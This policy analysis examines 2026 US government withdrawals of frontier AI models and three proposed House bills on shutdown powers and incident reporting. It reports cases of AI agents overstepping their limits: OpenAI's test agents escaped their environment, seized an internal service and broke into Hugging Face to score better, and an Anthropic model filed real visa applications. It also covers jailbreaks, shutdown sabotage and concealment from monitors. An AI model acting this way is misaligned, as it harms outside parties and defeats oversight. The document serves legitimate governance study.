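The administration responds that developers choose to take part. The order's text supports this, and so does some of the history. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024, and it favours extending that practice because it needs no new legal power. OpenAI also said it had agreed to the GPT-5.6 preview. But in June officials also decided which customers could have the model, which they had not done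 in the earlier tests.

Just Security argues that a mandatory permit without a basis in statute would quickly fail in court. That may be one reason for the government to keep the arrangement informal. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no order to challenge. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 and was not among the first 20 had even weaker grounds for a legal challenge.

The two sides are partly describing different things, since a system can be voluntary in law and compulsory in practice. Whether it is compulsory in practice depends on what happens to a developer that refuses, and Anthropic is the only possible example. An official told Axios, as quoted by Transformer, that the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models" and failed. If that happened before the launch on 9 June, Anthropic turned down a voluntary request and lost both models three days later,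 which would strongly support the critics. If the official meant the calls on 12 June, the dispute was about a particular jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that the government had raised no objection before the launch, which favours the second reading.

OpenAI's behaviour also supports the critics to some extent. It wanted an open launch and said so publicly, but it accepted customer-by-customer approval two weeks after the export-control order. It may have wanted good relations with the government, but it also had good reason to fear a similar letter.

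### Whether advance review prevents sudden withdrawals

Fable 5 had already been through much of what the framework offers, including a government review, yet it was offline three days after its launch. Outside testing had pointed to the problem, since Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed which test result should stop a launch, or which later discovery should lead to a withdrawal. The framework may contain such a rule, but none appears in the leaks.

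Testers can measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, and a month is long enough to find many dangerous abilities. Advance review should therefore make surprises about a model's abilities rarer, at least in hacking, the only ability the order tells the government to measure. The review could still miss a new danger in biology.

Jailbreaks are harder to find in advance because the public can spend far more time looking for them than testers can. Suppose 30 government testers each work eight hours a day for 20 days, a total of 4,800 hours. If a million people use the model on its first day and one in 100 spends half an hour trying to get past its safeguards, they will spend 5,000 hours on it that day. Most will be less skilled than the testers, but it takes only one of them to find a jailbreak the testers missed.

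A limited preview also makes it easier to withdraw a model. If someone had found a serious flaw in GPT-5.6 during the 13-day preview, OpenAI could have cut off about 20 known companies without interrupting anyone else's work, much as Anthropic removed SK Telecom's access to Mythos. The preview also gives defenders time to repair their own systems. One official said in June that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could take a few weeks. That reason for delay applies even if testers find nothing wrong with the model. However, trusted companies have little reason to attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards will survive a public launch.

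Review before release also misses models that a developer never plans to release. On 5 July, two days before the reported approval of GPT-5.6, OpenAI staff discovered that agents in the company's hacking tests had taken control of an internal service. It is unclear whether the officials reviewing GPT-5.6 heard about this. The research model behind most of the later attack on Hugging Face would never have had a launch-ready version to submit for review.

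## July to December 2026: proposals for a lawful emergency power

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let officials order a company to stop running a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Congress had not passed either bill by the end of November. Neither the unpublished testing framework nor the September accord gives officials this power.

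### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives and presented it as an answer to both of the summer's cases. Their press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

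The bill applies to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offers that system to others through a hosted service or an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

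CISA will have to revise the revenue condition because, read literally, it excludes new models. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. The agency could solve this by treating all of a company's models as one technology. The other conditions seem broad enough to cover a cloud company that rents out another company's model, which matters because Anthropic could not cut off its own models on Amazon's service.

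Within the same 90 days, CISA would require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also consider requiring milder tools, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used as the title of their 2023 paper.

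### How a shutdown order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order after determining "that a covered incident has occurred". The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and could go as far as a full shutdown.

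The company must then preserve the model weights and its records of what the system did, tell users as far as practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. DHS checks compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary, and reports to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order. The bill sets no deadline for that report.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to rule on the petition, and a petition not decided by then counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

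If Anthropic had received such an order instead of the export-control letter, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it could have petitioned until 5:21 p.m. on Sunday and would have had an answer by Friday 19 June. A successful petition would have ended the shutdown at least 11 days before the Commerce Department did. But the official who issued the order would also have ruled on the petition, and could have refused it by doing nothing. Orders have no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting them.

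DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a chance for a hearing. A developer that takes in $100 million a day could afford the higher fine for a while, so the more serious threat is probably that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, the same deadline as California's. That is too slow to prompt an emergency order, so DHS would usually have to learn of the danger from someone else or from a company that chose to report early.

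### Would a narrow jailbreak count?

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses. The incident must also take one of four forms:

- *Sabotage of a shutdown.* Something interferes with a lawful instruction to switch the system off.
- *Serious harm.* The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
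- *Concealment.* The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- *Loss of control.* The system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator".

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 in June probably fits none of these. Nobody had tried to switch the model off, nobody had shown any harm, and the model had hidden nothing. Only loss of control arguably applies. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, and Anthropic did not intend Fable 5 to write exploit code. But the bill's wording concerns the goal that the system pursues. Fable 5 was pursuing the goal Amazon's researchers had given it, which was to fix flaws in some code, and Anthropic wants the model to repair code.

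DHS could cite one of the bill's examples of lost control, in which a system alters its own safety restrictions without authorisation. But that example requires the system itself to alter the restrictions, and in a jailbreak a person gets around them. Amazon could also say its researchers were running a structured test.

Even a universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would probably not qualify under the bill until someone had used it to cause mass harm. That is a large gap in a bill whose sponsors say it deals with models that have "insufficient guardrails". Congress could close it by adding a trigger based on a model's capability or on how much a jailbreak unlocks. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July could help with the second trigger, if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

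### Would an intrusion during a test count?

The attack on Hugging Face began inside ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of hacking ability, so the outcome depends on whether the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" applies. DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one.

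OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment. The test was still running when the agents broke into Hugging Face, and they did so to get better results in it. Both readings are plausible, and leaving a court to choose between them during an emergency would be risky.

Even if DHS won that argument, it might have been able to restrict only GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a minor role in the attack, and not the research model behind most of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the research model. Sol was on sale, but had earned nothing the year before. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it fits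 the case so poorly.

The exclusion is meant to protect testing. Testers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a company would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But tests have caused several of the known incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. A better exclusion would cover only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test.

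CISA has already helped write a more suitable definition. In October it published voluntary guidance with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the NSA on incidents during training and evaluation. As Hoefer summarises it, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. That would clearly include the OpenAI case. It would leave out jailbreaks, because the guidance separates what a model does unprompted from what an attacker makes it do.

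### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. The potential harm would have to be as great as in the state laws, for example more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An order could cover development and internal use, so it could apply to a model like OpenAI's research model. It could also apply only to certain users, uses or channels, or only while a particular safeguard is missing.

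The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Every order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restriction, and any repair that would remove the risk.

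The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide. The government must hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Courts can review a final order, but before then they can hear only constitutional claims.

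Under these rules, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would have had to tell Anthropic in writing in June what the danger was and what would end the order. The company would not necessarily have been back online sooner. The 18-day shutdown would have fitted within one provisional order, so Anthropic could not have made an ordinary legal challenge to it. If the company had applied on 12 June to have the order lifted, the answer would have been due on 26 June, the day Lutnick actually allowed Mythos 5 back for selected institutions.

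Lutnick would also have had to decide that Amazon's bypass could contribute to a disaster on this scale. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A textbook that describes the same flaw would therefore help the developer's case, but a rival's chatbot apparently would not. Anthropic could reply that help from a chatbot anyone can use is publicly available. The two clauses do not give a clear legal answer to the main factual dispute of 12 June.

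The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop any other attempt. But the bill might not have blocked the June letter, because Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, and the government could have called that a different kind of risk.

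Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the strongest proposal Congress has produced on frontier AI, but finds gaps in its coverage. The strictest outside checks apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a company that spends heavily before it sells anything would escape them. Officials could also raise but not lower the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing. This limit on changing the threshold would weaken the emergency power too.

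### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran had introduced another bill by himself on 25 June, according to GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It comes closest to requiring companies to report unexpected capabilities, but it gives no one the power to stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has used them. These include abilities that could materially speed up attacks on important software or help people obtain weapons they could not otherwise make. Developers would also have to report near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. When serious harm is imminent or under way, the deadline would be shorter, and the department would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving the report.

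The bill excludes test results more narrowly than the Kill Switch Act does. It leaves out behaviour "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", and only if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly if it were. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. Under the bill, the company would arguably have had to report this by 12 July, a day after the attack on Hugging Face began. An agent had also reached the internet without permission in late May, which the company would have had to report by early June. Writing that report, five weeks before the attack, might have made someone at OpenAI ask how the agent got out.

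OpenAI could have objected that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking. The bill tries to make companies less inclined to look for such arguments by limiting how their reports can be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer, and governments could use it to respond to a danger but not to regulate the company. Hoefer explains that a candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew, helps prevent the next incident but is also very useful to someone suing the company. A power to stop models makes candour riskier still, because under the Kill Switch Act a company's own report could provide the grounds for shutting down its product.

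### The bills side by side

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Nobody |
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | – |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | – |
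| Company's deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent |
| Highest fine | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | $2 million a day |
| House committee | Homeland Security | Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology | Energy and Commerce |

The Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank that called the current arrangement a licensing system, has proposed principles but no bill. The principles would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act meets most of these conditions but has no override. The Kill Switch Act provides for court review and a report to Congress, but its orders are not temporary.

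The think tank wants its safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used". This is a better answer to the June letter than the FRONTIER Act's clause, because officials could not avoid the safeguards by giving a different reason. The think tank also wants the safeguards to cover restrictions on open-weight models. It has not suggested any deadlines, so it is unclear how quickly a court or Congress would have to act.

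Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then Democrats will control the House and he will be the fourth-ranking member of their leadership. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to its two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill's main difficulty is that it would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later Broadband Breakfast reported that the revised text had not appeared. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the reporting bill as introduced and referred to committee, with no co-sponsor.

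Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that the House had yet to bring any of the 11 bills to the floor. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee then published a framework for catastrophic risks.

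### Should a government be able to stop a model?

Supporters of a legal power to stop AI models argue first that it would let officials act faster. Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, says in Lieu's press release that frontier systems will soon be able to run hacking operations "at machine speed". With a clear power, an official could respond without first working out which old law might apply. But a lack of legal power caused little of the delay in the summer's two cases. The Commerce Department issued its June order about a day after Amazon's warning, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that the attacking models were its own. The power would help most when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act. Officials say Anthropic did that on 12 June, and Anthropic denies it.

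Officials may also misread a technical report in an afternoon and cut off hospitals and security teams that depend on the model. Supporters can answer that it makes sense to act on incomplete evidence, because a company can switch a model back on but nobody can recall a released pathogen. But then somebody has to check the evidence soon afterwards. The Kill Switch Act's five-day ruling is quick but comes from the same official, and under the FRONTIER Act a developer could wait 30 days for the outcome of a hearing.

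Critics on the right and left fear political abuse. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, warns in the headline that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a Whim". The headline overstates the power, since the bill requires a specific kind of incident and lets a company go to court. The Center for American Progress fears favouritism, for instance towards a company in which the president's family has invested. The reply is that the government has already stopped two models under a law with almost no checks, so Congress can reduce the danger of abuse by writing a narrower power. The narrower power would do this only if it replaced the old practice. The FRONTIER Act tries to replace it, while the Kill Switch Act would add a second power and leave export controls as they are.

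The last objection is that stopping one model achieves little if others can do the same thing. No American official can withdraw Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that matched Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests. The objection is a good one if the danger is what users can learn from a model, and a shutdown can then at most allow time for repairs. It is much weaker when a model is acting by itself. If a company's agents are breaking into a hospital's computers, stopping them helps the hospital even if equally capable models exist elsewhere. The Kill Switch Act is therefore easier to defend as a response to loss of control than it would be as a response to jailbreaks.

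Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll concerned companies' technical ability, which is easier to agree on than a government's right to order a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who says that no law guarantees even that ability. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last known version of its research model, so the requirement would have a practical effect.

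### Someone to call

On 12 June, officials needed about 75 minutes to reach Anthropic's chief executive. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to register three contacts with the Commerce Department, so that officials could try someone else if the first didn't answer. This might save an hour in an emergency. But the duty would begin a year after the bill became law. The bill does not require the contacts to answer at night or to have the authority to switch anything off. O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to settle both points in their emergency plans.

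The government also needs a contact point. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to create a confidential channel through which developers and the public could report critical safety incidents. A new under secretary for AI security would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public. The bill sets no deadline for reading either kind, so a researcher's report of a dangerous prompt, sent on a Friday evening, might go unread until Monday.

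The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA also creates channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Emil Michael's early-warning system, which the administration's AI task force ordered the same month, may become another channel. Companies could then have several places to report to without knowing which office decides whether to withdraw a model.

### Independent technical judgement

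The FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to examine the largest developers. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It would have seven days to report that a newly discovered capability had invalidated its earlier approval. Both deadlines would start only when the verifier reached its conclusion, so the full delay could be much longer.

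Verifiers would already know the developer's systems and staff, which would save days in an emergency. They would also have records that outside experts such as Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report in June, did not have. But each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent examiner, though it could also reward leniency. The department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, but by then the public would have been exposed to them.

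The bill does not create a neutral panel to settle a dispute like the one on 12 June. Its expert panels would advise only on licences, and the Commerce Secretary could choose the officer who hears a developer's challenge. The Secretary could issue a provisional order first and ask a panel to test the evidence over the next few days, so independent advice need not delay the shutdown. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the government's testing centre, to give everyone shared methods for comparing models. An earlier draft of the bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year.

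### Graded orders and a route back

Congress could combine the Kill Switch Act's list of measures short of a shutdown with the FRONTIER Act's rules for ending a shutdown, each of which is better than the other bill's version. An official would first choose the mildest measure that contained the danger, such as suspending one pattern of use, and the order would lapse unless someone justified it again.

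Choosing a milder measure takes time, because officials must understand the danger well enough to know what would contain it. Giving notice, as the FRONTIER Act would require, also takes time, but the bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it received on 12 June might have met the requirement.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer who wanted to restore a model would have to meet the conditions in the order and could expect an answer within 14 days of applying. That is slow if engineers fix the problem overnight, but a shorter deadline would require testers who can start the same day. Under the October guidance, companies should reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before a system resumes. O'Brien and colleagues wanted outsiders to take part in testing. Each of these steps lengthens the outage, and there will be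 strong pressure to skip them when people rely on the model at work.

### Notice to critical users and allies

The Kill Switch Act would require a company to tell users about an order as soon as practicable, and CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules. Neither requirement needs to delay an order. The list of safety-critical customers that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would go further and take only minutes to use if a company had already prepared it.

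Advance public notice of a withdrawal also reaches attackers while the model is still online. Anthropic's announcement on 12 June could have alerted them in this way, because Fable 5 was still available. Warning hospitals and power companies privately, then notifying the public once access had ended, would avoid most of that risk.

The FRONTIER Act does not require notice to users. The Commerce Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days but is required to publish only final orders, so officials could keep a provisional order out of the public record for 45 days. Customers would notice that the model was gone but might not learn why.

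None of the three bills requires officials to warn allied governments. Kerry's proposal to use the international network of AI safety institutes for reviews and Chatham House's call for emergency backchannels come closest. A message to a prepared list of foreign agencies would take minutes and could go out with the order. Agreeing in advance on which agencies to list and what the message may reveal about secret evidence would take much longer.
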